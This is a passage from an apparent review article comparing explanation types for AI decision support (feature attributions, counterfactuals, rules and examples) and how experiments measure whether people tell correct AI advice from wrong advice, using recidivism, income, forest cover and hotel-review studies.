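# Examples, counterfactuals, rules and feature attributions compared: which help people tell good AI advice from bad?

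## The explanation types and how reliance on advice is measured

In AI decision support, a model gives predictions as advice to a person who makes the final decision. The advice might be a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, a forecast that a borrower will default, or a suggested diagnosis. Some of the advice is wrong, and the person stays in charge partly to catch the errors. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make model outputs understandable, have proposed attaching an explanation to each piece of advice. The explanation can be a similar past case, a typical case, a change to the input that would have reversed the prediction, a rule, or a score for each input feature.

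Such an explanation may help people spot wrong advice, or it may only make all advice more persuasive. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME, one of the best-known explanation methods, describes a doctor who learns that a model diagnosed flu because the patient had a headache and was sneezing, though the absence of fatigue counted against it. The doctor can then use medical knowledge to accept or reject the diagnosis. The paper also cites earlier findings that explanations made people accept more film recommendations. Accepting more diagnoses, however, helps patients only if the extra diagnoses accepted are correct.

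*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (November 2026) reports an experiment in which participants received advice from an AI that combined several kinds of input, with or without an explanation in ordinary language. Explanations raised the share of cases in which people followed correct advice or overrode wrong advice. The rise was 2.1 percentage points when the advice came as one combined recommendation and 3.8 points when it came separately for each kind of input. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference well within what chance could produce. The overall gain therefore came from cases in which the AI was right. The paper cautions against taking the result as evidence that explanations help people tell correct advice from incorrect.

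Appropriate reliance means accepting AI advice when it is correct and rejecting it when it is wrong. Overreliance is accepting wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting correct advice. The acceptance rate is the share of all advice that people accept. Discrimination is the acceptance rate for correct advice minus the acceptance rate for wrong advice. If an explanation makes people accept correct and wrong advice more often by the same amount, the acceptance rate rises but discrimination stays the same.

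Few experiments have compared explanation types. Most of those that did date from 2019 to 2024 and used small classifiers, models that sort cases into a few categories. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) noted in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* that most earlier studies had tested feature scores, and only a few had tested examples, rules or counterfactuals.

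### One defendant and five kinds of explanation

The example here is an invented model that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Its score is 2 × (prior offences) − 0.1 × (age − 20), and it predicts reoffending when the score is above 2. A defendant aged 35 with two prior offences scores 4 − 1.5 = 2.5, so the judge receives a prediction of reoffending. The average defendant in the population is 30 years old, has one prior offence and scores 1. The population is also invented, as are the neighbour and the prototype in the table.

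| Explanation type | Definition | What the judge sees |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Scores for how much each input feature mattered, as a list, bar chart, word highlight or image heatmap | Prior offences +2, age −0.5 |
| Counterfactual explanation | A small change to the input that would have reversed the prediction | With one prior offence instead of two, the prediction would have been no reoffending |
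| Rule-based explanation | An if-then condition under which the AI gives the same prediction | If a defendant has two or more priors and is under 40, the prediction is reoffending |
| Nearest-neighbour explanation | One or more past cases that resemble the present case, with or without their true outcomes | A defendant aged 33 with two priors: predicted to reoffend, did not |
| Prototype | A case or image part chosen as typical of a class | A defendant aged 24 with four priors, typical of the "will reoffend" class |

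LIME produces feature attributions for any model, without access to its inner workings. It makes many copies of the case with parts of the input switched off, such as words deleted from a text or patches of an image greyed out, and records the model's output for each copy. It then fits a simple linear model to those outputs, counting copies close to the original case more heavily and limiting the number of features to keep the result short. The weights of the fitted model are the explanation. For the invented defendant, a linear fit to the raw features would recover the formula, because the score is already linear, rising two points per prior offence and falling a tenth of a point per year of age. If a model is strongly non-linear even close to the case, as Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

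SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, scores features using a method from cooperative game theory. It starts from the model's average output, reveals the features one at a time, and records how much each one changes the expected output. This change can depend on the order, so SHAP averages over all orders, or over a sample when there are too many. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that add up one score per feature, only these averages (known as Shapley values) meet three conditions at once: the scores sum to the model's output, a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score doesn't fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

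For a linear model with independent features, the calculation simplifies to the feature's weight times the difference between its value and its average. Two priors against an average of one gives 2 × (2 − 1) = +2. Age 35 against an average of 30 gives −0.1 × (35 − 30) = −0.5. Adding these to the average score of 1 gives the model's score of 2.5.

The result depends on the comparison group, which the person looking at a bar chart may never see. If the average defendant had three priors instead of one, the same person with the same prediction would get −2 for prior offences. Their record would then appear to count in their favour, even though it pushed the score over the threshold.

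A large attribution score does not show that a feature decided the outcome either. In *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) construct a system with three yes-or-no features, here called A, B and C, all of them present. The system's score is A + B + 10AC + 10BC, which comes to 22, and it acts when the score is at least 1. The Shapley values, which average each feature's contribution across the six possible orders, are 6 for A, 6 for B and 10 for C. Yet removing C leaves a score of 2 and the same decision. Removing A or B alone leaves 11, so the decision changes only if both are removed. If the Shapley values are computed for the decision instead of the score, C correctly drops to zero, and A and B get one half each. But Fernández-Loría and colleagues also build a second system with those same values in which removing either A or B is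 enough, so the values do not show what would have to be different for the decision to change.

Counterfactual explanations address that question directly. In the standard formulation, which Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, take from earlier work by Wachter and colleagues, a search looks for an altered input that minimises the sum of two penalties, one for failing to reach the other prediction and one for moving far from the original case. With one prior offence instead of two, the defendant scores 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, well below the threshold of 2. Changing the defendant's age to 40 while keeping both priors also changes the prediction, because the score is then exactly 2 and no longer above the threshold.

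Which of these changes is smaller depends on how one compares an offence with a year. Mothilal and colleagues divide each change by the feature's typical spread in the training data (the median absolute deviation). If that spread is one offence and four years, then removing one offence is a change of 1 and adding five years is a change of 1.25, so the search returns the change in offences. If the spread in age is ten years, adding five years is a change of only 0.5, and the search returns the change in age. Their system, DiCE, looks for several counterfactuals at once, with a third term in the sum that rewards differences among them. It starts from randomly chosen points and improves them step by step. A user can also freeze features or limit their range, which matters here because people cannot remove their past offences.

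Fernández-Loría and colleagues define a counterfactual more narrowly, as a smallest set of features that reverses the decision when each takes a reference value such as the average. Only prior offences qualify here, because setting them to the average of one lowers the score to 0.5, whereas setting age to the average of 30 raises it to 3. Whether age belongs in the explanation therefore depends on which definition is used.

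DiCE was meant for people like rejected loan applicants, who want to know what to change before applying again. In experiments on advice, people see the same kind of output but have to decide whether the prediction is right. A counterfactual gives them a fact about the model that anyone can check by entering the altered case and seeing whether the prediction changes. A LIME score, by contrast, comes from a simplified approximation of the model and may misdescribe it.

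A rule shows how far a prediction extends to other cases, which a single counterfactual does not. *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the kind of rule that later experiments use, called an anchor. An anchor is a condition that the case meets and under which the prediction almost always stays the same, whatever the other features are. An anchor's precision is the share of cases meeting the condition that get the same prediction, and its coverage is the share of all cases that meet the condition.

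*MAnchors* (2025) describes the search as starting from an empty rule and trying to add each available condition. The search estimates the precision of each resulting rule by sampling cases that fit it. If any rules reach the required precision, the search returns the one among them with the widest coverage. Otherwise, it keeps the most precise rule and adds another condition.

For the defendant, the rule "two or more priors" alone has exceptions, since someone aged 45 with two priors scores 1.5. Adding "under 40" removes them all, because even a 39-year-old with exactly two priors scores 2.1. The rule's length depends on the precision required. Ribeiro and colleagues required about 95%. If fewer than one in twenty people with two or more priors were exceptions, a search with that threshold would stop after the first condition and leave out age.

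Ribeiro and colleagues argue for rules over LIME because a linear explanation doesn't show which cases it covers. A reader who learns that a feature counted against one person cannot tell whether it would count against the next. A rule applies only where its condition holds, but it doesn't show how much each feature mattered. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, treats anchors as a borderline case because they don't give features scores. Rules can expose absurd behaviour quickly. Ribeiro and colleagues found that when a question contained the word "What", one system that answers questions about pictures answered "banana" about 95% of the time.

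Nearest-neighbour explanations and prototypes show cases instead of describing the model's calculation. A program finds the nearest neighbour by measuring the distance between the present case and each stored case, so the result depends on the choice of distance measure, as it does for counterfactuals. A prototype represents a class and need not resemble the present case. Methods such as MMD-critic, which Mothilal and colleagues mention, pick a small set of prototypes from the data, along with "criticisms", which are cases that the prototypes represent badly.

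Chen and colleagues draw attention to what is shown with the example. Some studies show only the AI's prediction for the similar case, while others add the true outcome. A judge who sees that a near-identical defendant did not reoffend, although the model predicted it, learns a fact about the world that an explanation of the model's calculations doesn't contain. One such case is weak evidence, since another similar case might have suggested the opposite. But "example-based explanation" in a study's title can mean either version, or a prototype, and these give people quite different information.

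### What people do with the advice

Experiments collect decisions in one of two ways. In a single-decision design, people see the case and the advice together and answer once. In an initial-then-final design, they decide alone, see the advice, and then decide again. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance by behaviour, most of them from 2023 to 2025. Twenty used an initial-then-final design and four used a single-decision design, and some papers used both.

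If people answer once before seeing the AI's advice, researchers can tell whether the advice changed their minds or they already agreed with it. But Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2024), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, prefer to ask only for a decision made with the advice, because many workplaces never ask for an independent human judgement first and because people may stick to their first answer. Someone who has already answered "will not reoffend", for example, may be harder to persuade than someone who has not yet answered.

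The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight possible patterns. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, compare the labels that different research groups give these patterns. The fourth column below shows the older practice, which is based only on the advice and the final answer. The last column follows Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, who also use the first answer.

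| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Label from advice and final answer | Place in RAIR or RSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Left out |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Left out |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Failure in RAIR |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate | Success in RAIR |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Failure in RSR |
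| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Success in RSR |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Left out |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate | Left out |

Schemmer and colleagues leave out the four patterns in which the first answer and the advice are both right or both wrong. If the person agrees with the AI from the start and keeps that answer, we can't tell whom the person relied on. If the person abandons an answer that the AI confirmed, the change reflects something other than reliance. They also give an ethical reason for collecting the first answer, which is that it matters whether the AI's advice led someone into a mistake or the person would have made it alone.

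The remaining four patterns give two ratios:

RAIR (relative AI reliance) = wrong first answers corrected after correct advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met correct advice

RSR (relative self-reliance) = correct first answers kept after wrong advice ÷ all correct first answers that met wrong advice

Both ratios run from 0 to 1. A person who always switches to the AI's answer has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and these values are reversed for a person who never switches. A more persuasive explanation makes people switch more often, which raises RAIR and lowers RSR, so the ratios suggest better judgement only when one rises without a matching fall in the other. Another scheme, which Raees and Papangelis call the dominance view, names all eight patterns according to whether the AI's influence did good or harm. Two of their 22 studies use it, ten follow Schemmer and colleagues, and ten keep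 the older labels. An experiment with bird photographs also took into account whether the explanation itself was correct.

In an invented example, a person judges 20 cases, each with two possible answers. The AI is right on 14 and wrong on 6. Working alone, the person is right on 9 of the 14 cases the AI gets right and 3 of the 6 it gets wrong, or 12 of 20 in all. After seeing the advice, the person corrects 2 of the 5 mistakes that the AI could have fixed, so RAIR is 0.4. The person also keeps 2 of the 3 correct answers that the AI contradicted, so RSR is 0.67. The person changes no answers that already agreed with the AI's. The final answers match 11 of the 14 correct pieces of advice, or 79%, but this overstates reliance on the advice because the person had already reached 9 of those 11 answers alone.

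In this example, RAIR is calculated from only five cases and RSR from three. Ratios based on so few decisions vary a lot by chance, so a study needs many participants or many deliberately chosen AI errors to estimate them reliably.

Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a support vector machine, a small classifier with 86% accuracy. They picked the reviews so that exactly half of the advice was wrong. One group saw only the advice, and the other also saw LIME highlights on the words that mattered most to the classifier. RAIR was 29.6% without highlights and 38.9% with them, a difference of borderline statistical significance. RSR was 71.9% without highlights and 69.5% with them. Schemmer and colleagues argue that the highlights didn't just make people rely more on the AI overall, because that would also have lowered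 RSR significantly. But RSR did fall slightly, and a non-significant result doesn't rule out a real decrease.

### How accuracy can rise without better discrimination

Many studies report the accuracy of people's final decisions as the main result, and 16 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review include it. Accuracy is what ultimately matters to the people affected by the decisions, such as defendants or patients. But it can be a very misleading measure of whether an explanation helps people detect errors, as a short calculation shows.

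Suppose a task has two possible answers. Let *a* be the accuracy of the AI, *c* the share of correct advice that people accept, and *w* the share of wrong advice that they accept. A final decision is right in two situations. The AI is right and the person accepts the advice, which happens in a share *a* × *c* of all cases. Or the AI is wrong and the person rejects the advice, which happens in a share (1 − *a*) × (1 − *w*). With only two options, rejecting a wrong answer means giving the right one. So:

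accuracy = *a* × *c* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *w*)

Now let an explanation make all advice more persuasive, so that *c* and *w* both rise by the same amount *d*. The first term grows by *a* × *d* and the second shrinks by (1 − *a*) × *d*. The net change is:

change in accuracy = (2*a* − 1) × *d*

Accepting more of the AI's advice, right and wrong alike, raises accuracy whenever the AI is right more than half the time. If the AI is right 87% of the time, a ten-point increase in acceptance adds 7.4 points of accuracy. If it is right 62.5% of the time, the same increase adds 2.5 points. Discrimination, *c* − *w*, stays the same in both cases.

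Schoeffer and colleagues prove the special case in which people cannot tell good advice from bad at all, so that *c* and *w* both equal the acceptance rate *A*. Expected accuracy is then (1 − *a*) + (2*a* − 1) × *A*, a straight line that climbs as people accept more. Writing *D* for discrimination and letting *c* and *w* differ again adds one term:

accuracy = (1 − *a*) + (2*a* − 1) × *A* + 2*a*(1 − *a*) × *D*

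The last two terms show that greater acceptance raises accuracy more when the AI is better, because there are fewer errors to catch. With an AI that is 87% accurate, ten points more discrimination at an unchanged acceptance rate adds only 2.3 points of accuracy, less than a third of what ten points more acceptance adds. With an AI that is 62.5% accurate, ten points more discrimination adds 4.7 points and ten points more acceptance adds 2.5.

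A person can become more accurate with advice while getting slightly worse at separating good advice from bad. The invented person with 20 cases was right 60% of the time alone and 65% with advice. Before the advice appeared, the person's answers matched 64% of the correct advice and 50% of the wrong advice, a gap of 14 percentage points. Afterwards they matched 79% and 67%, so the gap shrank to 12 points.

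Schoeffer and colleagues give a more extreme illustration with an AI that is 70% accurate. At first, people accept half of its advice at random, so their decisions are 50% accurate. One explanation makes them accept only 30% of the advice, all of it correct. Another makes them accept 90%, including all the wrong advice. Both explanations raise accuracy to 60%, but discrimination, as defined here, is +43 points with the first and −14 with the second.

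At an AI accuracy of 50%, the factor 2*a* − 1 is zero, so extra acceptance by itself does not change accuracy. This is an advantage of the balanced hotel-review test, because final accuracy translates directly into discrimination. A final accuracy of 53.9% without highlights means a gap of 7.9 points, and 56.3% with highlights means a gap of 12.6. The final accuracies did not differ significantly between the groups, but the change in accuracy from first to final answer did, with a loss of 1.6 points without highlights and a gain of 2.5 with them. The drawback is that people met far more errors than the classifier normally makes, and they might treat advice differently if it were right six times out of seven.

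Discrimination needs a comparison group too, because people can show some of it without any explanation. A person who is right on 60% of cases, regardless of whether the AI is right, will agree with 60% of its correct advice and 40% of its wrong advice without looking at it, a gap of 20 points that comes from their own knowledge. The gap in one group therefore shows little about the effect of explanations, but a single-decision study can still isolate that effect by randomly assigning people to different explanation types and comparing the gaps between groups.

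The most demanding standard is complementary performance, in which the person and the AI together are more accurate than either alone. Schemmer and colleagues reserve the label "appropriate reliance" for results that reach this standard. Their own hotel-review experiment did not, since people with advice were not significantly more accurate than people without it. Someone who cannot tell good advice from bad will on average do no better than the AI, and will match it only by accepting everything. To beat the AI, a person has to override more wrong advice than correct advice, so the more accurate the AI is, the less of its advice a person can override. If the AI is right 90% of the time, anyone who accepts less than 80% of its advice is certain to be less accurate than the AI.

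In a small sample, a person can still appear to succeed by chance. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate the odds for someone who randomly picks seven of an AI's ten recommendations to accept, when seven of the ten are right. The person's expected accuracy is 58%, but the chance of scoring above the AI's 70% is 11 in 60, or about 18%.

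## Randomised experiments on recidivism, income and forest cover

*Are Explanations Helpful?* (Wang and Yin, 2021) compared four types of explanation with each other and with unexplained advice. In one experiment, 782 people predicted recidivism, meaning whether defendants would reoffend within two years. In the other, 561 people predicted whether spruce or fir was the main tree in an area of forest. Participants made an initial and then a final prediction for each of 32 cases. The model's confidence was high for some cases and low for others.

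The four types were feature importance, feature contribution, nearest neighbours and counterfactuals. The first two are feature attributions. Researchers generally use "importance" for how heavily a model depends on a feature across all cases, and "contribution" for how much the feature raised or lowered one prediction. If defendants in the invented reoffending model typically differ by one prior offence and ten years of age, a typical difference in priors moves the score by 2 points and a typical difference in age moves it by 1. An importance chart therefore puts priors first for every defendant. But for a 60-year-old with one prior offence, the contributions are 0 for priors and −3 for age, so this person scores below average because of age alone, which the importance chart does not show.

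*Are Explanations Helpful?* judges each type of explanation by whether it helps people understand the model, recognise when the model is uncertain, and calibrate their trust in it. Survey questions at the end tested understanding, and the mix of confident and uncertain predictions made it possible to test whether people noticed uncertainty.

All the explanation types can in principle show that a particular prediction was a close call, except an importance chart that is the same for every case. A counterfactual that needs only a tiny change points to a close call, and so do neighbours with conflicting outcomes. Contributions that nearly cancel out can also be a sign of low confidence, but Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, warn that ordinary users may miss it. A sensible-looking reason can appear at the top of the chart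 whether or not the model is confident. The defendant from the earlier example has contributions of +2 and −0.5, which look decisive, but the score is only half a point above the threshold, and the chart doesn't show where the threshold is.

### Appropriate trust, overtrust and undertrust

Wang and Yin divide trust calibration into appropriate trust, overtrust and undertrust. These correspond to the usual meanings of appropriate reliance, overreliance and underreliance, which do not depend on the person's first answer.

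Other researchers define overtrust and undertrust more narrowly. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), overtrust means switching from a correct first answer to the AI's wrong one, and undertrust means keeping a wrong first answer when the AI suggests the right one. These failures lower RSR and RAIR respectively. Participants switched to wrong advice in about a third of the cases where they could have been misled, and ignored correct advice in about half of the cases where it could have helped. A person who starts with a wrong answer and then receives wrong advice counts as overtrusting under the broader definition but not under this one, so overtrust rates from the two kinds of study are not comparable.

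When a task has only two possible answers, appropriate trust in the broader sense is the same as a correct final answer. If the model is usually right, an explanation can therefore raise appropriate trust just by making people follow more of its advice, even if they get no better at telling good advice from bad.

Wang and Yin did not measure discrimination, but one can calculate it from their measures of overtrust and undertrust. If overtrust is a share of the wrong advice and undertrust is a share of the correct advice, discrimination is 1 minus their sum. An explanation that lowers one without raising the other therefore improves discrimination.

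On the recidivism task, feature contribution met more of the three goals than the other explanation types. Counterfactuals did not seem to improve calibrated trust there, even though their advocates say they resemble how people explain things to each other. On the forest task, many of the explanations met none of the three goals. Wang and Yin conclude that the effects of explanations vary greatly with how much people know about the subject. The recidivism result favours feature contribution on a familiar task, but meeting more goals is weaker evidence than a measured improvement in telling good advice from bad, because two of the three goals concern understanding and awareness of uncertainty.

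The wording of a counterfactual may matter too. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) reports an experiment that tested ordinary and "interval" counterfactuals against no explanation. An interval counterfactual gives a range of values that would reverse the prediction, such as "at any age from 40 up" instead of "at age 40". Only the interval version made people rely on the AI significantly more than no explanation did, and this effect disappeared when the experimenters hid key features of the case. But greater reliance may include more reliance on wrong advice.

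### Does knowledge of the subject explain the difference?

Knowledge might matter because it lets people check an explanation. Someone who believes that a long criminal record predicts reoffending can check whether a model's contribution scores make sense for a particular defendant. But if they don't know how elevation affects spruce trees, they can't check a score for elevation, so the explanation gives them no reason to doubt the prediction.

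In a pilot study, 83% of participants told Wang and Yin that they knew more about recidivism than about forest cover, though these self-reports may not match what they actually knew. Participants were randomly assigned to explanation types within a task, but not to levels of knowledge, so a difference in results between the tasks could reflect something other than knowledge.

One such difference is how well people do without the model. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated an earlier experiment and again found that ordinary people predicted reoffending about as accurately as algorithms, although the algorithms were more accurate on three other datasets. Someone who can nearly match the model has useful information of their own to weigh against its advice, while someone close to guessing about forest cover would do best to accept almost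 everything from an accurate model, whatever explanation comes with it. On this account, the gap in skill between the person and the model is what matters, and it may have little to do with how knowledgeable the person feels.

People also bring moral views and suspicions to predictions about defendants, which they are unlikely to do with predictions about forest cover. In a later recidivism experiment, one participant assumed that the algorithm was racist, so they lowered its scores for Black defendants.

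The two experiments also differed in size. If Wang and Yin divided people evenly among the five groups, there were about 156 people per group for recidivism and 112 for forest cover. All else being equal, the margin of error would then be nearly a fifth wider on the forest task, making a real effect harder to detect. An explanation can have a significant effect on one task and a non-significant effect on the other even when the two effects are about the same size, so researchers have to test the difference itself to show that the effects differ.

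*Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) casts some doubt on the idea that knowledge is enough. It describes two studies of predictive policing software, which forecasts crime. The participants differed in expertise, but neither study found that appropriate trust depended on whether people saw an explanation or what form it took. People in the first study reported the most trust when they saw hybrid explanations, which combine more than one format, but the second study did not find this difference.

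Wang and Yin's journal version, *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2022), covers three experiments and adds a more complex model. Even with this model, feature contribution again met more of the goals on a task that people felt they knew about. This is informative because contribution scores are easiest to learn from when the model is simple. In the invented linear model, each extra prior offence always adds two points, so a careful reader could work out the formula from enough cases. In a complex model, the same offence might count for a lot in one case and very little in another.

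The new result makes it less likely that feature contribution helped only because the first model was simple. But it concerns only the familiar task, so it does not separate the effect of knowledge from that of other differences between the tasks. A more direct test would keep the forest task and the model the same, and teach a random half of the participants about trees before they start. If contribution scores improved discrimination only among those who had the lesson, that would be good evidence for Wang and Yin's interpretation.

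### Counterfactuals and SHAP scores on pretrial data

*Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?* (Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai, 2023) reports an experiment in which crowd workers also predicted reoffending. It compared counterfactuals from DiCE with SHAP attributions. The data came from defendants in the United States whom courts had scored with COMPAS, a commercial risk-assessment tool. Ibrahim and colleagues trained their own model on six features, including age, prior convictions and the current charge. They used a gradient-boosted classifier, which combines many small decision trees. Given one defendant who reoffended and one who did not, it would score the reoffender higher about 68% of the time.

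After exclusions, 559 people remained, and each rated 30 defendants on a scale from 0 to 10. A baseline group saw only the defendant's profile, and a second group also saw the model's score. Four more groups saw the score with an explanation:

| Explanation | What participants saw |
|---|---|
| Diverse counterfactuals | Three altered profiles that would reverse the model's risk category, with changes to any of the six features |
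| Selective counterfactuals | Three altered profiles, with changes only to age, prior convictions or the seriousness of the charge |
| Complete attribution | All the features that raised the score and all those that lowered it, in order of importance |
| Selective attribution | Only the top feature in each direction |

Ibrahim and colleagues used a single-decision design and graded each rating with the Brier score, the squared distance between the forecast and what happened. If someone rates a defendant 7 out of 10, the error is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the defendant reoffends and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if not. The prediction score is 1 minus the average error, so higher is better.

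The model's prediction score was 0.80, and people who saw its advice without an explanation scored 0.76. Ibrahim and colleagues report gains, where a group's gain is its improvement over people who saw no advice, divided by the model's improvement over those same people. The reported gains imply that people who saw no advice scored about 0.71.

| Group | Prediction score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Model score only | 0.76 | 0.56 |
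| Diverse counterfactuals | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Selective counterfactuals | 0.74 | 0.38 |
| Complete attribution | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Selective attribution | 0.75 | 0.47 |

None of the four explanations improved accuracy significantly over the model's score alone, and all had slightly smaller gains than the score did. The attributions did a little better than the counterfactuals, and complete attribution came close to matching the score alone.

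A person who answered 5 for every defendant would have an error of 0.25 each time and a prediction score of 0.75. People without advice did worse than that, and people with advice did about as well. The model itself was only 0.05 better. Advice this weak left little room for any explanation to raise accuracy.

Results on other measures were more mixed. At the end of the experiment, participants rated how accurate and how fair the model was. Each participant had seen a different set of defendants, so the model's performance varied between participants, and Ibrahim and colleagues could check whether the ratings varied with it. Accuracy ratings matched differences in the model's accuracy only in the group with diverse counterfactuals, and fairness ratings matched differences in its fairness only in the group with complete attribution. Fairness here meant a small difference between Black and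 white defendants in the false positive rate, which is how often the model gave a high risk score to people who did not reoffend.

The split has a plausible explanation. A counterfactual shows what change would reverse a prediction, and an absurd change suggests that the model is unreliable. One participant noticed that the algorithm would have given a defendant a lower score for having more juvenile misdemeanour charges. A full list of attributions shows which features repeatedly raise or lower people's scores, which may make a pattern of unfairness easier to notice. But Ibrahim and colleagues didn't test these mechanisms, and the statistical evidence for the split is weak. They ran each check separately in five groups, and five independent tests at the usual 5% threshold have about a 23% chance of producing at least one false alarm. A significant result in one group but not another also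 doesn't show that the groups differed.

The third measure, calibration, is whether people used the model more when it was better. To calculate it, Ibrahim and colleagues first measured the model's influence on each rating. If the baseline group gave a defendant an average rating of 4, the model gave an 8 and a participant with advice gave a 6, the model's influence was 0.5, because the participant had moved halfway. The model had more influence on people for whom it happened to be more accurate. This was true in every group that saw the model's score, including the group with no explanation, so it is not evidence that the explanations helped. No group adjusted its use of the model according to the model's fairness, even though participants who saw complete attributions could apparently recognise unfairness.

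The counterfactuals helped people rate the model's accuracy and the attributions helped them rate its fairness, but neither made people's own predictions more accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest combining the two types, since they seem to provide different information. They did not test a combination, and they warn that it might overload people with information.

Calibration in this sense also differs from discrimination, which is whether people follow correct predictions more than wrong ones. Calibration is a comparison between people who saw a better set of predictions and people who saw a worse set. Ibrahim and colleagues did not measure discrimination directly. Their closest measure was a separate analysis of cases where the model made a false positive or false negative error. On these cases, people who saw diverse counterfactuals made significantly better predictions than people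 who saw only the model's score. No other explanation had this effect.

This suggests that counterfactuals help people catch errors, but the same group's overall prediction score was slightly lower than that of people given no explanation. If they did better when the model was wrong but no better overall, they probably did worse when it was right. This would happen if the counterfactuals had simply made people follow the model less or stay closer to the middle of the scale. The overall difference is small and could be chance, so we can't tell from the data whether people got better at judging the model's advice or only became more sceptical of it.

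Comments from participants suggest how a counterfactual might weaken the model's influence. One person usually lowered the risk rating when a defendant was close to the age at which the AI would have given a lower score. This is reasonable in a close call, but it would lower correct ratings as well as those that were too high. Other participants ignored the counterfactuals. One complained that they showed "how the algorithm could have decided differently but not why". Another found that the altered profiles involved strange crimes or extreme differences in age. DiCE, which is meant to produce varied examples, generated these at random, so the results may apply less to counterfactuals that change as little as possible.

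None of the explanations significantly reduced the gap between participants' false positive rates for Black and white defendants. Participants in every experimental group lowered the model's scores more for Black defendants than for white ones. The difference ranged from 0.15 points on the ten-point scale with no explanation to 0.59 with diverse counterfactuals. Several participants mentioned concerns about biased algorithms, so some may have been correcting for a bias they expected.

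The results also complicate Wang and Yin's account. Wang and Yin had found feature contributions most useful on this subject, and people who saw the model's advice said they were, on average, more familiar with criminal justice than with machine learning. Yet SHAP lists did not improve predictions. Several differences between the experiments might explain this. Ibrahim and colleagues asked for a rating from 0 to 10 instead of a yes-or-no prediction, did not ask for a first answer, and showed the features in ranked lists. Their participants were members of the public, whereas *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) examines how judges respond to counterfactuals in the same setting.

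### Rules on recidivism and income

Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2021), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, directly measured how well people told good AI advice from bad, but tested only one type of explanation. They used the anchor method of Ribeiro and colleagues, which produces if-then rules. They call it "anchor LIME", though it does not produce the feature scores that name might suggest. They chose it because earlier work had found that people predicted a model's behaviour more precisely from rules than from feature scores.

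The experiment had 300 participants, divided equally among six groups. Half predicted whether defendants in the COMPAS data would reoffend. The other half used records from a 1994 US census to predict whether people's incomes were above or below $88,000, a threshold adjusted for inflation. Within each half, one group had no AI advice, one had advice alone and one had advice with a rule. Everyone judged 50 cases after 10 practice rounds and learned after each answer whether it was right.

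The advice came from small classifiers. A support vector machine was right on about 69% of the recidivism cases that participants saw, and a two-layer neural network was right on about 84% of the income cases. People without advice were right on 63.7% of the recidivism cases, and neither advice nor rules significantly improved their accuracy. On income, people with advice were more accurate than people without it, but adding a rule made no significant difference.

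The income results show why a study needs a group that sees advice without an explanation. People who saw advice and a rule were clearly more accurate than people with no AI. If the study had included only these two groups, readers might have credited the rules with a benefit that could have come mostly from the advice.

To measure how well people told good advice from bad, Alufaisan and colleagues compared how often people's answers matched the AI's correct predictions with how often they matched its wrong ones. People followed correct predictions significantly more often, and the gap was larger for income than for recidivism. The rules had no significant effect on the size of the gap, and they didn't detectably increase how often people followed the AI overall.

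Some of this gap would exist even if people ignored the advice. On recidivism, their unaided accuracy of 63.7% could alone produce a gap of about 27 points, although the real figure may be smaller because people and models tend to find the same cases hard. Random assignment keeps this from biasing the comparison between advice with rules and advice without them.

The income task is also relevant to Wang and Yin's comparison of the recidivism and forest cover tasks. Switching from recidivism to income changed how well people told good advice from bad, whether or not they saw an explanation. The income data had more features per person, and the AI was considerably more accurate. Such differences can affect how people use advice even without an explanation, so a difference in results between two tasks is weak evidence that knowledge of the subject is responsible.

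Few people did better than the AI. Of the 100 who saw advice alone, 10 were more accurate than the predictions they had received, all of them on the recidivism task. Of the 100 who also saw rules, 4 did better than the AI. These numbers are too small to show that the rules did harm, but they are no evidence of the complementary performance that explanations are supposed to make possible.

One possible reason is that people paid little attention to the rules. The rules did not noticeably lengthen response times. The typical participant finished all 60 rounds in 18 minutes, or about 18 seconds per round, including a confidence rating and feedback. When asked about their strategies, 80 of the participants with advice mentioned only the data about the person, 39 mentioned both the data and the AI, and 16 said they had relied mainly on the AI. Alufaisan and colleagues suggest instead that extra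 information does not necessarily improve decisions, even when it is relevant. They also suspect that explanations may help only on tasks where the data are highly intuitive.

Alufaisan and colleagues argue that a small sample does not explain the lack of an effect. But they chose the sample size to have a good chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, and with 50 people per group they could easily have missed a smaller improvement in discrimination. The experiment also can't show whether another type of explanation would have worked better on the same cases. The small think-aloud study by Chen and colleagues, which included an income task, had more encouraging results for examples.

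## Loan and price experiments comparing counterfactuals with feature attributions

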